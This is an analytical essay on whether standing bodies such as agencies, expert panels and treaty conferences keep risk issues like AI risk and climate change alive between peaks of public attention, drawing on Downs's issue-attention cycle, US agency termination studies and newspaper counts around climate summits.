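# Standing institutions and the survival of risk issues between peaks of public attention

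## The claim, the terms and the record of attention to AI risk

Public attention to a danger seldom lasts. Nuclear war, climate change and pandemic disease have each dominated the news for a time and then given way to other subjects. While attention is high, governments and donors often set up standing bodies to deal with the danger, such as agencies, expert panels, treaty conferences, foundation programmes, nonprofits and offices that advise legislators. These bodies have staff, budgets, duties and schedules that do not depend on current public attention. Turning public concern into such bodies is called institutionalization.

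A common claim is that standing bodies keep a risk issue alive through its troughs, the periods when the public and the press have turned to something else. If they do, an office opened during a scare may be the scare's most lasting effect, but if they don't, the office may survive and still make little difference to the danger. This matters for AI risk, meaning the possible harms of artificial intelligence from fraud and job loss up to human extinction, because most government bodies that deal with it are only a few years old.

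### Downs's cycle

The usual starting point is the issue-attention cycle, which Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, proposed in order to explain why Americans take up domestic problems suddenly and then drop them largely unsolved. The cycle has five stages:

1. In the pre-problem stage a bad condition exists and some experts are already alarmed, but the public has not noticed.
2. In the stage of alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm, dramatic events wake the public up, and people believe that a solution is close.
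3. People then realize what real progress would cost, both in money and in sacrifices by groups that benefit from things as they are.
4. Intense interest gradually declines, because some people get discouraged, others feel threatened or bored, and a fresher issue is entering its own second stage.
5. In the post-problem stage the issue passes into a long twilight of lesser attention, with occasional revivals.

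The last stage differs from the first because the institutions, programmes and policies created at the peak of public enthusiasm "almost always persist", Downs wrote, and often have some effect after attention has moved on. An old issue may also regain public interest, or parts of it may become attached to a newer problem that dominates attention. He therefore expected issues that had been through the cycle to get more attention and effort, on average, than issues nobody had yet discovered.

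Downs supported the remark about persistence with a single example, the Office of Economic Opportunity, which the US government had created for its War on Poverty and which still existed in 1972. But Congress replaced the office with a Community Services Administration in 1975 and closed that in 1981. Downs gave no count of such bodies. Peters and Hogwood (1985) tested the idea in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, using almost fifty years of changes to US federal organizations.

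Downs also did not think that every problem goes through the cycle. Those that do tend to hurt a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and lack lasting excitement. AI risk fits this description only in part. Powerful companies benefit from the technology, and few people have so far suffered badly from it. But the worst outcomes would harm everyone, and AI keeps making news without help from the people who worry about it. This gives some reason to expect that attention to AI risk will not fade the way attention to urban poverty did.

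### Four outcomes under one word

"Persist" can mean several things, and people often switch between them when arguing about standing bodies. A body survives if it still legally exists and has staff and a budget. The work continues if somebody, in that body or elsewhere, still does what the body was set up to do. Public attention returns if news coverage, searches or concern in polls rises again. Readiness means that when the next opportunity comes, people who know the subject are available with worked-out proposals, and decision-makers use them.

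Suppose a dam bursts and a government founds an Office of Dam Safety with forty inspectors. Fifteen years later, the office has the same name and a slightly larger budget, but its staff spend their time processing permits for hydroelectric plants, and nobody has inspected a dam since the last chief inspector retired. Someone counting agencies would record this as a success. When the next dam bursts, though, the office will have no inspection records to give reporters and no repair plan to give the minister. Conversely, the government might close the office while a university group continues inspecting dams under contract.

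Real cases are seldom so clear-cut. Peters and Hogwood warn that a government can split, merge and move its organizations while the policies stay the same, and that a policy can change inside an organization that looks the same from outside. They cite the Army Corps of Engineers, which changed its approach to the environment without much change in its structure. A possible AI example is the US AI Safety Institute, which the government has twice renamed and which is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The new name alone doesn't show whether the institute's work has changed. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects the new Congress to ask how the mission has changed and what testing the centre still does.

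A body that keeps working when public attention is low can supply five things. It preserves knowledge, because somebody continues the measurements and remembers which remedies failed. It offers careers, without which young scientists and officials will hesitate to specialize in the subject. It provides money for slow research that newspapers aren't asking for. Its fixed calendar of reports and meetings gives ministers and journalists a reason to return to the subject when nothing alarming has happened. Finally, it provides access to decision-makers, which may be the largest advantage institutions have over outside campaigners. Peters and Hogwood observe that once a government runs a programme on an issue, nobody has to prove any longer that the issue deserves official concern, and the programme's employees and clients have something concrete to defend. They may defend their jobs more keenly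 than the programme's original purpose.

### Attention to AI risk since 2014

No single data series covers public attention to AI risk from 2014 to the present. The record comes from newspapers, search data, company filings and polls, which measure different things and sometimes conflict.

The modern rise in attention to AI risk is usually dated to 2014 and 2015. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, and that year Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk warned publicly that advanced AI might threaten humanity. Newspaper coverage of AI had started rising earlier. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) had crowd workers rate thirty years of *New York Times* articles. They found that optimistic and pessimistic coverage both rose steeply from 2009, with two to three times as many optimistic articles as pessimistic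 ones. Newspapers rarely presented AI as a potential catastrophe, however. The Conversation's *How apocalypse became a secular as well as religious idea* reports that AI was practically absent through 2015 from newspaper articles using the word "apocalypse", so an ordinary reader could easily have missed the warnings that specialists remember from those years.

The period from 2016 to 2021 looks quiet mainly in comparison with the years that followed. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, counted *Wall Street Journal* articles that contain at least one AI term and at least one word for risk, such as "threat", "fear" or "crisis". They made up 0.31% of the newspaper's articles in 2016 and 7.70% in 2025, on a clear upward trend that steepened after 2022. The average for the decade was about 2%, so the share must have stayed low for most of it. Older studies also found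 growing coverage but disagreed about its tone. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024) reports that Nguyen and Hekman found AI became ubiquitous in four news outlets in the mid-2010s, with an increasingly critical tone, while other researchers found mostly positive coverage. These counts show low, slowly rising attention, and none shows a fall after 2015. During this period a few funders, including Open Philanthropy, kept paying for research on AI risk.

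OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking for a pause in the training of the most powerful models. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In November the British government held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The Conversation reports that 2023 was the first year in which "apocalypse" articles touched on AI more often than on nuclear weapons.

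Other counts suggest the 2023 peak was broader and less apocalyptic. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that the share of AI articles with some language of danger rose from 37.7% before the chatbot's release to 44.8% after it. The increase was moderate, and much of the extra alarm probably came from growth in AI coverage of every kind. References to "AI risks" without mention of what was at risk also became more common. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) found a jump in Swedish press articles starting in January 2023, which was largest for short-term risks such as unreliable facial recognition and only modest for long-term ones.

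Whether a trough followed depends on the measure. In company reports there was none. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) finds that the share of annual reports mentioning AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 30.4% in 2024 and 41.2% in 2025. But annual reports are a poor gauge of public mood, because companies write them on a schedule, with legal advice, and can easily copy a risk from one year's list into the next. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the 2023 letter, the statement and the summit, which suggests there was hardly a peak to fall from. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots. Search indices usually set their own highest point at 100, however, so a late spike can make earlier interest look flat.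 In polls, the share of people concerned about losing control of AI held steady at about 60%, while some surveys recorded less worry about AI harms and others a growing, cautious optimism.

In 2026 AI became prominent again, this time in electoral politics. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports a Gallup survey in which 27% of American workers worried that technology would make their jobs obsolete, seven points more than a year earlier. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), in the AI policy newsletter *Transformer*, cites a September poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity". WilmerHale called AI a newly prominent issue in the November midterm elections, in which candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots.

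Yet very few voters put AI first. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports October polls in which fewer than 0.5% of respondents to one national survey named AI or data centres as the issue that mattered most to their vote, and 3% in another called AI the country's most important problem. Campaign professionals treated the subject as more important than that. Technology and AI ranked sixth among topics in Democratic advertising, and one advertisement in Montana featured a safety researcher warning of human extinction. After the vote, Hashim (2026) judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI had not decided votes outside certain local races and ballot measures, but that strong federal legislation had become much more likely.

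These findings are compatible, because people can believe a danger is grave and still rank it below the price of food. Much of AI's new prominence also came through older worries about work, household bills and children, which is close to what Downs meant when he wrote of an issue attaching itself to another. This complicates the question of whether AI risk will survive as an issue, because a voter who is angry about a data centre adds to the count of people concerned about AI but may have no view on the testing of advanced models.

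The newspaper series has the same weakness. Shen read the twenty most typical articles for each of eighteen topics and found that 165 of the 360 discussed an actual or possible harm from AI. The rest had passed the keyword filter for other reasons. For example, a story on Harvard's endowment mentioned AI in one place and a political threat to universities in another. Shen also matched the topics to a standard list of AI risks, and the category for failures and safety problems in AI systems themselves received no weight. The steepest and longest of the curves is therefore a poor measure of attention to the risks that AI safety institutes were founded to study.

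AI risk therefore has no well-documented trough in public attention. Attention was low but not falling before 2022, and the measures show different trends after 2023. Bodies founded since then have hardly had to operate through a long period of little public attention.

### Attention, institutions and danger move together

Even a clear trough in attention would not be enough to test the claim. Suppose a government founds an agency during a scare, attention fades, and ten years later attention returns and the government passes a law. The agency may have caused this, but the danger may also have grown in the meantime, in which case public attention might have returned without the agency.

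Timing cannot separate these possibilities, because governments tend to create and reorganize bodies when the public is already worried. Peters and Hogwood found that organizational activity peaks during or just after the peak of public concern. Public attention can also help institutions survive, since a legislature that hears from anxious voters is more likely to renew a budget. The bodies that survive may then be those whose issues never faded much, and anyone who studied only the survivors would credit them with the public's steady interest.

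AI is a clear example of this difficulty. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), fears of an AI catastrophe were higher than ever in November 2026, and the trigger was a report that AI had greatly accelerated Anthropic's own development work. Government institutes, summits and specialist funders already existed, and some of them may have helped officials make sense of the news. But the immediate cause of the alarm was a change in the technology, and the alarm would very likely have come without these institutions.

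Testing the claim that standing institutions keep risk issues alive between peaks of public attention requires an estimate of what would have happened to an issue if the institution had not existed. Since nobody can observe that directly, the closest substitutes are cases in which a legislature abolished an institution while the problem continued, reports and meetings scheduled independently of the news, and records of who wrote the proposals that a government later adopted. Even abolition, which seems to offer the clearest evidence, can mislead, because a legislature may close an institution after its members have lost interest in the issue, in which case some of the later decline in attention would have happened anyway.

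## What theory predicts and what counts of US agencies show

The claim that standing bodies keep a risk issue alive through its troughs depends on four premises:

1. Peaks of public attention lead governments and donors to create standing bodies.
2. These bodies outlast the peaks.
3. The bodies that survive keep working on the original problem.
4. Their work shapes later policy.

The claim needs all four premises, so it is less likely to be true than any one of them. If each premise held independently in four cases out of five, all four would hold in only about two cases out of five. Political scientists have counted in some detail how many US federal agencies were created and how many ended. These counts are fairly good evidence on whether attention leads to new bodies and whether those bodies last, but poor evidence on what the bodies do.

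### How a burst of attention leaves institutions behind

In *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, the political scientists Baumgartner and Jones attribute the creation of new bodies to policymakers' limited time. Legislators can work on only a few issues, so they prefer those on which something may happen, and that depends on what other legislators are about to do. An issue can therefore make no progress for years and then suddenly attract many legislators. A school shooting may not change many minds about guns, but supporters of gun control see that others may now act, which gives each more reason to join them. This is positive feedback, in which one change makes the next more likely.

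These bursts of public attention are short, but legislators use them to make large decisions about institutions, such as what an agency must consider and who may take part in its decisions. The institutions remain after public concern fades, and Baumgartner and Jones write that they "may be the most important legacies of agenda access". Negative feedback then sets in, as fixed procedures and a settled idea of the policy's purpose keep decisions close to where they were, sometimes for decades.

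This theory supports the premises that peaks of public attention create institutions and that these institutions outlast the peaks. But it doesn't predict that the institutions will keep an issue in public view. Officials and experts who run a policy among themselves often have the most control when nobody else is watching. In Baumgartner and Jones's account, rapid change tends to come when the policy's good reputation fades and rival institutions get involved, as happened with nuclear power, pesticides and smoking. The established institution may well be defending the old policy by then.

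The theory also suggests that surviving bodies may not work on the whole problem. Most social problems have several causes, and legislators usually give a new body a mandate to deal with one of them. For instance, a welfare agency distributes aid to poor people, and a radically different approach to poverty would be outside its mandate. When another side of the problem becomes prominent, the government often creates another body, and the jurisdictions begin to overlap. An agency's aims may also shift when it brings outside groups into its decisions to survive, a process called co-optation. A body's influence on later policy may depend less on its existence than on policy entrepreneurs, people who keep a proposal ready until an opportunity comes.

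### The reassurance effect

A visible institution might also reduce public concern, because people who hear that the government has an agency for a danger may conclude that somebody is handling it. Thorson and Pralle (2024), in *Stories of Policy Success and Failure*, describe the resulting dilemma for campaigners. Stories of success may make the public complacent, while stories of failure may alarm people but also convince them that government can't do anything useful.

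Some of the earlier experiments they review support the reassurance effect. Hornsey and Fielding (2016) gave people an optimistic, pessimistic or neutral message about progress in cutting carbon emissions. The optimistic message reduced their sense of threat and did not make them more politically engaged. Shepherd and Kay (2014) found that people who read about a government handling economic and environmental disasters competently were less engaged than people who read about incompetence.

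Thorson and Pralle found no such effect in their own pilot experiment. They gave 398 Americans a short news article about a federal policy on child health, schools or clean water. Half the articles described the policy as a success and half as a failure, with the verdict stamped across a picture of Congress. Readers accepted the verdict, rating the policies 3.8 out of 5 on average after a success story and 2.1 after a failure story. The failure stories also lowered trust in the government's ability to handle the issue by almost half a point on a five-point scale. But both groups thought the issue equally important and were equally willing to follow, support or give money to a nonprofit working on it.

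A pilot of this size could miss a small effect. It also had no control group that read nothing, so both kinds of story may have made the issue seem more important by mentioning it. And the articles described how well a policy had worked, whereas the reassurance argument is about people knowing for years that a responsible body exists. The effect is plausible but unproven, and it probably depends on what the body publishes. People may be calmed by knowing only that an inspectorate is in charge, but may not be if it issues an alarming report every year. Even if an agency does reassure the public, it can keep inspecting dams after people stop worrying about them.

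### Organizational changes from 1933 to 1982

Peters and Hogwood looked for the issue-attention cycle in the *United States Government Manual*, the official handbook of the US federal government. They did so partly because Downs did not make clear whether the public realizes the costs of progress before or after the government responds. If the public realizes them afterwards, programmes and agencies already exist when enthusiasm fades, and somebody has to make the effort to close them.

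They recorded every change in the structure of the government that they could find between 4 March 1933 and 1 July 1982, which gave them 2,071 events. They then sorted the events into fifteen policy areas and a remainder, and coded each as one of three types:

- an initiation, in which the government sets up a completely new organization
- a succession, in which it replaces an organization with one or more others that have similar tasks or clients
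- a termination, in which it abolishes an organization without replacing it.

An organization can also continue with the same task, which is called maintenance. Maintenance is not an event, so it does not appear in the data.

Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade for organizational change. Agriculture, commerce and public works peaked in the 1930s, defence in the 1940s, welfare and transport in the 1960s, and health and energy in the 1970s. Most areas also made up their largest share of all organizational change in their peak decade. International affairs was one of the exceptions, with its most events in the 1940s but its largest share in the 1960s.

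Peters and Hogwood measured public concern with 79 Gallup polls from 1935 to 1981 that asked Americans to name the country's most important problem. Respondents mentioned twelve of the policy areas. Organizational activity peaked in the same decade as public concern in seven of them, in the following decade in four, and earlier only in welfare. This is reasonable support for the premise that attention creates organizations, but the support is weaker if one counts only completely new organizations. Their creation peaked in the same decade as concern in five areas, a decade later in four, and a decade earlier in three (housing, welfare and economic policy).

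In areas that peaked in the 1940s or 1960s, for which there are data both before and after, organizational activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it. This is the finding closest to Downs's remark about persistence. New initiations were also higher, so the increase did not come only from governments rearranging or closing existing organizations.

Areas differ widely from this average, and the periods are unequal in length because the "1930s" in the data start in March 1933 and the "1970s" run to the middle of 1982. Measured per year, activity in defence still rose sharply, from about two events before its peak to about four and a half afterwards. Peters and Hogwood also list transport among the areas with markedly higher activity after the peak, but it had 59 events in the 27 years before 1960 and 22 in the twelve and a half years from 1970, so its yearly rate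 fell. They discuss education as an area that peaked in the 1940s or 1960s, although their table puts its peak in the 1970s.

Environmental policy, which was Downs's main example, shows what the numbers can and can't reveal. Peters and Hogwood give the totals, initiations and successions for each decade, and subtraction gives the terminations:

| Environmental organizations | 1960s | 1970 to mid-1982 | Total |
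|---|---|---|---|
| Initiations | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| Successions | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Terminations | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| All events | 11 | 22 | 33 |

Activity doubled from one period to the next, but half of the later events were terminations. The government founded six environmental organizations and abolished eleven without replacement, so the peak in activity does not necessarily mean that it was taking the environment more seriously. The count would be the same whether the closures were a retreat or sensible tidying after a hurried decade.

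The environmental figures also show a problem with counting by decade. Peters and Hogwood report that organizational activity on the environment peaked in the decade after public concern did. But the first Earth Day and the opening of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) both came in 1970, so the boundary between decades splits a single surge, and a delay of several months can look like one of ten years. The counts also give a small office the same weight as the EPA.

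A more serious problem is that the data do not record maintenance. An agency that inspected factories in the same way for thirty years would contribute one event, its founding, while an agency that three presidents reorganized without changing its work would contribute several. A decade with few events may have been a decade of steady work or of neglect. The data therefore measure how often governments revisited the structure of a policy area, but not the output of the organizations in it.

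The counts show that a wave of foundings is usually followed by successions, in which one organization replaces another. In commerce, successions rose from 38% of events in the 1930s to 76% in the 1940s. Peters and Hogwood suggest four reasons for this kind of change: the problem may have gone away, as it did for some wartime bodies; a government that founded many organizations quickly may have made mistakes; it may be unable to develop a policy without replacing the organization that runs it; or political priorities may have changed. Across all policy areas, their tables contain 973 successions and, by subtraction, 312 terminations, so the government replaced organizations about three times as often as it abolished them outright.

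### Whether agencies are immortal

The difference between replacing an agency and abolishing it also explains much of the long-running debate over how long agencies last. Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) compared the federal agencies of 1923 with those of 1973 and found that only 27 of the older group, or 15%, had disappeared. Many later writers took this as proof that agencies hardly ever disappear.

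Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, got a very different answer. He found that 251 of 426 agencies created by the US government between 1946 and 1997 had ended by the end of 1997. He gives this as 62%, but 251 of 426 is 59%, which is also the figure in Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. Even 59% understates the share that will eventually end, because some agencies were only a few years old when the count stopped.

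*The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) covers the 63 organizations that the US federal government set up during Franklin Roosevelt's first term, from 1933 to 1936. This group fits the premise about attention peaks better, since every organization in it was set up during a crisis. Just over half lasted no more than twelve years. Sixteen still existed in 2007, including the Social Security Administration and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

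| Study | Agencies followed | What counted as an end | Share that ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | Those existing in 1923, checked again in 1973 | Complete disappearance | 15% |
| Lewis | 426 created from 1946 to 1997 | Abolition with all functions, or a change of name, location and function together | 59% by 1997 |
| Boin and colleagues | 63 created from 1933 to 1936 | Abolition, merger or split | 75% by 2007 |

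Kaufman's low figure comes partly from his choice of agencies. His two lists omit any agency that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973. He therefore missed all the New Deal bodies that closed within twelve years, which are the kind of agency that a government founds in a hurry during a crisis. He also studied only the executive departments, which carried out many of the state's oldest and most basic functions, and he admitted that his selection favoured continuity.

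The rest of the difference comes from how the two studies define an end. According to *Do innovative organisations survive longer than non-innovative organisations?* (Glor, 2013), Kaufman counted an organization as dead only when it and all its components had disappeared. Lewis also counted agencies that lost their identity while some of their staff and functions carried on elsewhere, but not agencies that were only renamed or were moved whole into a larger one. Many of his terminations would therefore be successions in Peters and Hogwood's scheme. Hardly any agency would live long under a still broader view in *Organizational Demography*, that even a new name can count as the termination of an organization's previous form, as when the Dutch government renamed its air traffic agency in 1998.

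The American figure can't be assumed to hold for other countries or other kinds of public bodies. Glor reports a study of German federal agencies in which only 22 of the 140 created between 1949 and 2006 had ended, although that study too used its own definition. Lewis also left out purely advisory bodies and educational and research institutions, which are common ways of institutionalizing concern about a risk and may not end at the same rate as regulators.

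### When and why agencies end

An agency's risk of being closed depends on its age. Downs himself had put forward an old rule, in a 1967 book on bureaucracy, that the older a bureau is, the less likely it is to die. Carpenter and Lewis tested this rule in *Political Learning from Rare Events* (2004) by estimating the hazard of termination, which is the chance that an agency ends in a given year if it has survived until then. They argue that politicians learn about an agency slowly, because it seldom makes the news and the news is usually bad. Closing an agency is also expensive and hard to reverse, so politicians wait until they know more. If this is right, the hazard should start low, rise and then fall. In data on agencies from 1946 to 1997, the hazard was highest about five years after founding. Government AI institutes that opened in 2023 and 2024 will reach that age in 2028 and 2029.

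They used the same reasoning to make a less obvious prediction, that agencies should be safer when the government is short of money, and found that agencies were less likely to end when deficits were high. A closure brings severance payments, relocation costs and concessions to the agency's supporters, and the government often has to pay somebody else to do the work, although politicians usually present closures as a way of saving money.

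Politics strongly affects whether an agency survives, because the coalition that creates an agency tries to protect it and its opponents try to end it when they have the votes. Lewis found that the hazard of termination was about 67% higher when the president came from a different party than the president in office when the agency was founded. The hazard was about twice as high when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency, because an agency's defenders then had less power to block its closure. Agencies that Congress established by statute were about half as likely to end as those based on executive action.

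The New Deal bodies don't fit this explanation so well. Boin and colleagues found that 83% of those that died were terminated under a Democratic president and a Democratic Congress, so the founders' own party closed most of them. Eight were relief organizations, which lasted about eight years on average, and the poverty and unemployment they dealt with had subsided. The effect of legal protection was also less clear. Organizations based in law lived an average of 37 years, against 8.5 for those based on executive orders, but the difference was not statistically significant once the researchers controlled for other features. The effect of some protections also reversed as organizations aged. A board or commission at the top increased the risk of termination for roughly the first six and a half years and reduced it after that.

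These results suggest that a change of government endangers an agency more than fading public attention does, but they don't establish it. Neither Lewis nor Boin and colleagues measured public attention, so their figures can't show whether an agency is safer while its issue is in the news. They also didn't measure whether the surviving agencies still did their original work. Lewis notes that the death rate might be higher if it included agencies whose missions had changed so much that they were effectively different agencies.

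The high death rates of agencies exaggerate how much work stops. Governments seldom give up a function once a law requires it. The US government created a Council on Economic Policy in 1973, and an Economic Policy Board absorbed it only a year later, according to Wilson Quarterly. When Republicans wanted to abolish the Department of Energy in 1996, Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary told Congress that the overwhelming majority of its programmes would continue anyway. O'Leary had an obvious interest in saying so, but Carpenter and Lewis agree that programmes often outlive their agencies. But Glor cites a study by Corder that followed federal credit programmes instead of organizations and found that 56% of the programmes ended within 26 years.

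A count of terminations treats an agency whose work mostly ends the same as one whose work mostly continues elsewhere. Lewis describes an example of each from 1995. The new Republican majority in Congress eliminated the Bureau of Mines, along with more than 1,200 jobs and most of the bureau's functions. It also ended the independence of the National Biological Service, but most of that agency's staff and functions moved to the US Geological Survey.

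## Newspaper counts around climate reports and conferences

Newspaper counts can partly show what a standing body does for its issue between crises, because some bodies publish reports and hold meetings on dates set well in advance. When coverage rises around such a date, the news can't have caused the event, and unrelated alarms are unlikely to coincide with it year after year. Researchers have studied these scheduled events most closely for climate change.

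### The climate calendar

Two bodies supply most of the fixed dates. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies founded in 1988, assesses published research rather than doing its own. Every five to eight years, its volunteer authors produce an assessment in three volumes, on climate science, on impacts and adaptation, and on ways to cut emissions. Governments must approve each volume's summary line by line before it is released. The volumes usually come out months apart, so one assessment can make news several times. The countries in the 1992 UN climate convention have met every year since 1995, except in 2020, when the pandemic delayed the meeting. These Conferences of the Parties (COPs) usually last two weeks in November or December.

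News organizations can prepare for a COP in ways they can't for a flood. Editors book flights and commission background articles, and ministers arrive with statements. *The Event-Centered Nature of Global Public Spheres* (Wozniak, Wessler and colleagues, 2021) describes journalists from many countries working side by side for two weeks among officials and campaigners. *Media Attention for Climate Change around the World* (Schmidt, Ivanova and Schäfer, 2013) points out that campaign groups also concentrate much of their effort on these weeks. Some of the coverage around a COP may therefore result from campaigns that groups would have run anyway but moved to November.

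### German newspapers from 1990 to 2021

The most detailed measurements come from Germany. For *Climate summits and protests have a strong impact on climate change media coverage in Germany*, Lochner, Stechemesser and Wenz (2024) collected almost nine million articles from nine newspapers and found about 90,000 that contained at least one climate term. They calculated the share of each newspaper's articles that mentioned climate change each week, which averaged 1.56%.

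They then ran a panel regression, which in effect compares each newspaper with itself. The model estimates how much higher a newspaper's climate share was around a COP than in other weeks of the same year. It accounts for long-run trends and other events that might have affected coverage in the same weeks, such as elections, disasters abroad and climate-related Nobel Prizes. It also covers the three weeks before each event and the five weeks after it, to capture effects that start early or fade slowly. COPs nearly always come late in the year, so a seasonal pattern in coverage could look like an effect of the conference, but the results held up when the researchers controlled for the season.

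| Event | Total added to climate share, in percentage points | Weeks affected | Climate attention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| COP | 2.6 | 5 | 1.03 |
| IPCC publication | 1.1 | 2 | 1.31 |
| Extreme rainfall in Germany | 0.88 | 2 | 0.62 |
| New German climate law | 0.53 | 4 | 1.73 |
| Climate protest | 0.49 | 4 | 3.34 |
| G7 or G8 summit | 0.27 | 1 | 0.17 |
| Heat wave in Germany | 0.23 | 1 | 0.18 |

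COPs had the largest and longest effect. In the week a conference opened, the climate share rose by 0.80 percentage points, about half its usual level. Coverage was higher for five weeks, from the week before the opening to three weeks after it. The conference takes up two of those weeks, so the extra coverage lasted only about two weeks after it ended.

The climate attention ratio measures whether an event leads newspapers to write about climate change more generally. It is the event's effect on all climate coverage divided by its effect on coverage of the event itself, both in the week of the event. A ratio of 1 means one extra climate article for each extra article about the event. The ratio of 1.03 for COPs means that nearly all the extra climate articles were about the conference. For IPCC reports, newspapers published about thirteen extra climate articles for every ten about the report,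 so the report apparently prompted some journalists to write about climate change without mentioning the report. The ratio for heat waves is low because most of the extra articles on heat didn't mention climate change.

The high ratio for protests comes from dividing a small effect (0.17 points in the week of a protest) by a much smaller one (about 0.05), so it does not mean the effect was large. Articles also counted as protest coverage only if they named a climate movement, so a story about pupils skipping school for the climate would count as wider climate coverage if it didn't name the movement.

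G7 and G8 summits are scheduled too, but climate is only one item on their agenda. They added little to climate coverage over the whole period, and in the 1990s coverage fell slightly during them, perhaps because other summit topics took up the space. A fixed date evidently helps an issue much more when the meeting is about that issue alone.

All these effects are small compared with a year's climate coverage. Suppose a newspaper publishes 1,000 articles a week. At the average share of 1.56%, about 16 of them mention climate change, or about 811 a year. A COP adds 26 articles over five weeks (2.6 percentage-point-weeks in the study's units), equal to roughly 3% of the yearly total. An IPCC publication adds 11 articles, or about 1.4%. In a year with one of each, the two events together would account for less than 5% of the newspaper's climate coverage.

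These figures leave out any effect that the institutions have on coverage throughout the year. The model compares weeks within the same year, so it would attribute a general rise to the year and not to the conference. Yet a reporter hired to cover COPs may also write about climate in March, and an opposition party may attack the government in June for missing a target it accepted at a COP. The German study therefore shows that conferences produce short pulses of coverage, but it can't show whether they also raise the level between pulses.

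A COP added 0.56 points in the week it opened in the decade to 2001, 0.51 in the next decade and 1.4 in the decade to 2021. COPs were the only events with a significant positive effect in the first decade, which suggests that a scheduled meeting can get an issue into the newspapers while it is still fairly obscure. But regularity can't explain why the effect later nearly tripled, because the meetings were equally regular in all three decades. Newspapers probably gave the conferences more space because the subject had become more important to them and their readers, and because more was at stake in Paris in 2015 and Glasgow in 2021.

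### Other countries and longer periods

Schäfer, Ivanova and Schmidt (2013), in *Climate change coverage*, report similar results for newspapers in Australia, Germany and India between 1996 and 2010. UN climate summits and the activities of large environmental groups such as Greenpeace strongly increased coverage in all three countries. Floods and IPCC reports increased it only in Germany. Neither long-term temperature trends nor extreme weather had a systematic effect in Australia or India. This is good evidence that the increase in coverage around COPs isn't peculiar to Germany, but the extra effect of IPCC reports might be.

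Schmidt and colleagues' comparison of 27 countries suggests that treaties may also affect coverage between conferences. From 2001 to 2009, climate change appeared in 0.91% of articles in countries with emission targets under the Kyoto Protocol and in 0.62% elsewhere. Reporters can check all year round whether a government is meeting a legal target. However, the countries with targets were also mostly rich, and their newspapers can more easily afford environmental reporters. The comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

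Wozniak and colleagues estimated two effects of the climate conferences on newspaper coverage: a temporary rise in the weeks of each COP and a lasting change from the Paris conference onwards. They collected 19,593 articles that dealt substantively with climate change, published between July 2012 and December 2019 in two newspapers each from Germany, India, South Africa and the United States. The Paris conference fell near the middle of this period. The averages in the first column below are their totals divided by the 391 weeks of the study.

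| Country | Average articles a week | Extra articles a week during a COP | Lasting change after Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 8.7 | 12.7 | not significant |
| India | 21.6 | 13.5 | 11.4 more a week |
| United States | 18.0 | 10.7 | 2.5 more a week |
| South Africa | 1.8 | 2.0 | not significant |

They conclude that coverage quickly returned to its earlier pattern after each conference. That is a fair summary for Germany and South Africa, but their estimates show significantly more coverage in the United States after Paris, and much more in India. The conference may not have caused these increases, because the estimates include the effects of everything else that happened after November 2015. For example, Donald Trump's 2017 announcement that the US would leave the Paris Agreement produced a peak in American newspapers. Wozniak and colleagues make the same reservation about their before-and-after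 comparisons.

By contrast, the Fridays for Future school strikes, which began in August 2018, were associated with a lasting rise in coverage in Germany, South Africa and the United States, and a temporary one in India. The movement had few features of a standing body, such as a large staff or government funding, but it protested every week, while a COP meets once a year. Here too, other causes may explain the changes in coverage.

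Conferences may influence what newspapers write about more than how much they write. Most of the nine topics the researchers tracked peaked during the Paris conference, including the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C and each country's pledge on its own emissions. Both ideas came out of the negotiations, and journalists could hardly have reported on national pledges without a process for collecting them. The pledges remained a specialist subject, however, with less than 2% of all topic mentions, compared with 63% for extreme weather.

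The German finding that a COP affects coverage for weeks is compatible with the four-country finding that coverage soon returns to normal, because they concern different lengths of time. If a conference affects coverage for five weeks, its effect lasts longer than that of a heat wave, which affects coverage for one week, but coverage is still at its usual level for the other 47 weeks of the year. An annual conference can produce such increases for decades without raising the level between them.

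### From Copenhagen to Paris

The best time to look for an effect of scheduled events on coverage is when attention is low, as it was for climate change after the Copenhagen conference of December 2009. In most of the 27 countries that Schmidt and colleagues studied, coverage had risen in late 2006 and early 2007, at the time of Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth*, the Stern review of the economics of climate change and the IPCC's fourth assessment. It stayed high until Copenhagen, which produced one of the highest peaks in the record. Governments failed to agree on the new treaty they had hoped for there, and coverage then seems to have declined. The researchers mention frustration with the negotiations, the financial crisis and shrinking newsrooms as possible reasons. If frustration was one of them, the conference itself contributed to the decline by raising expectations it could not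 meet.

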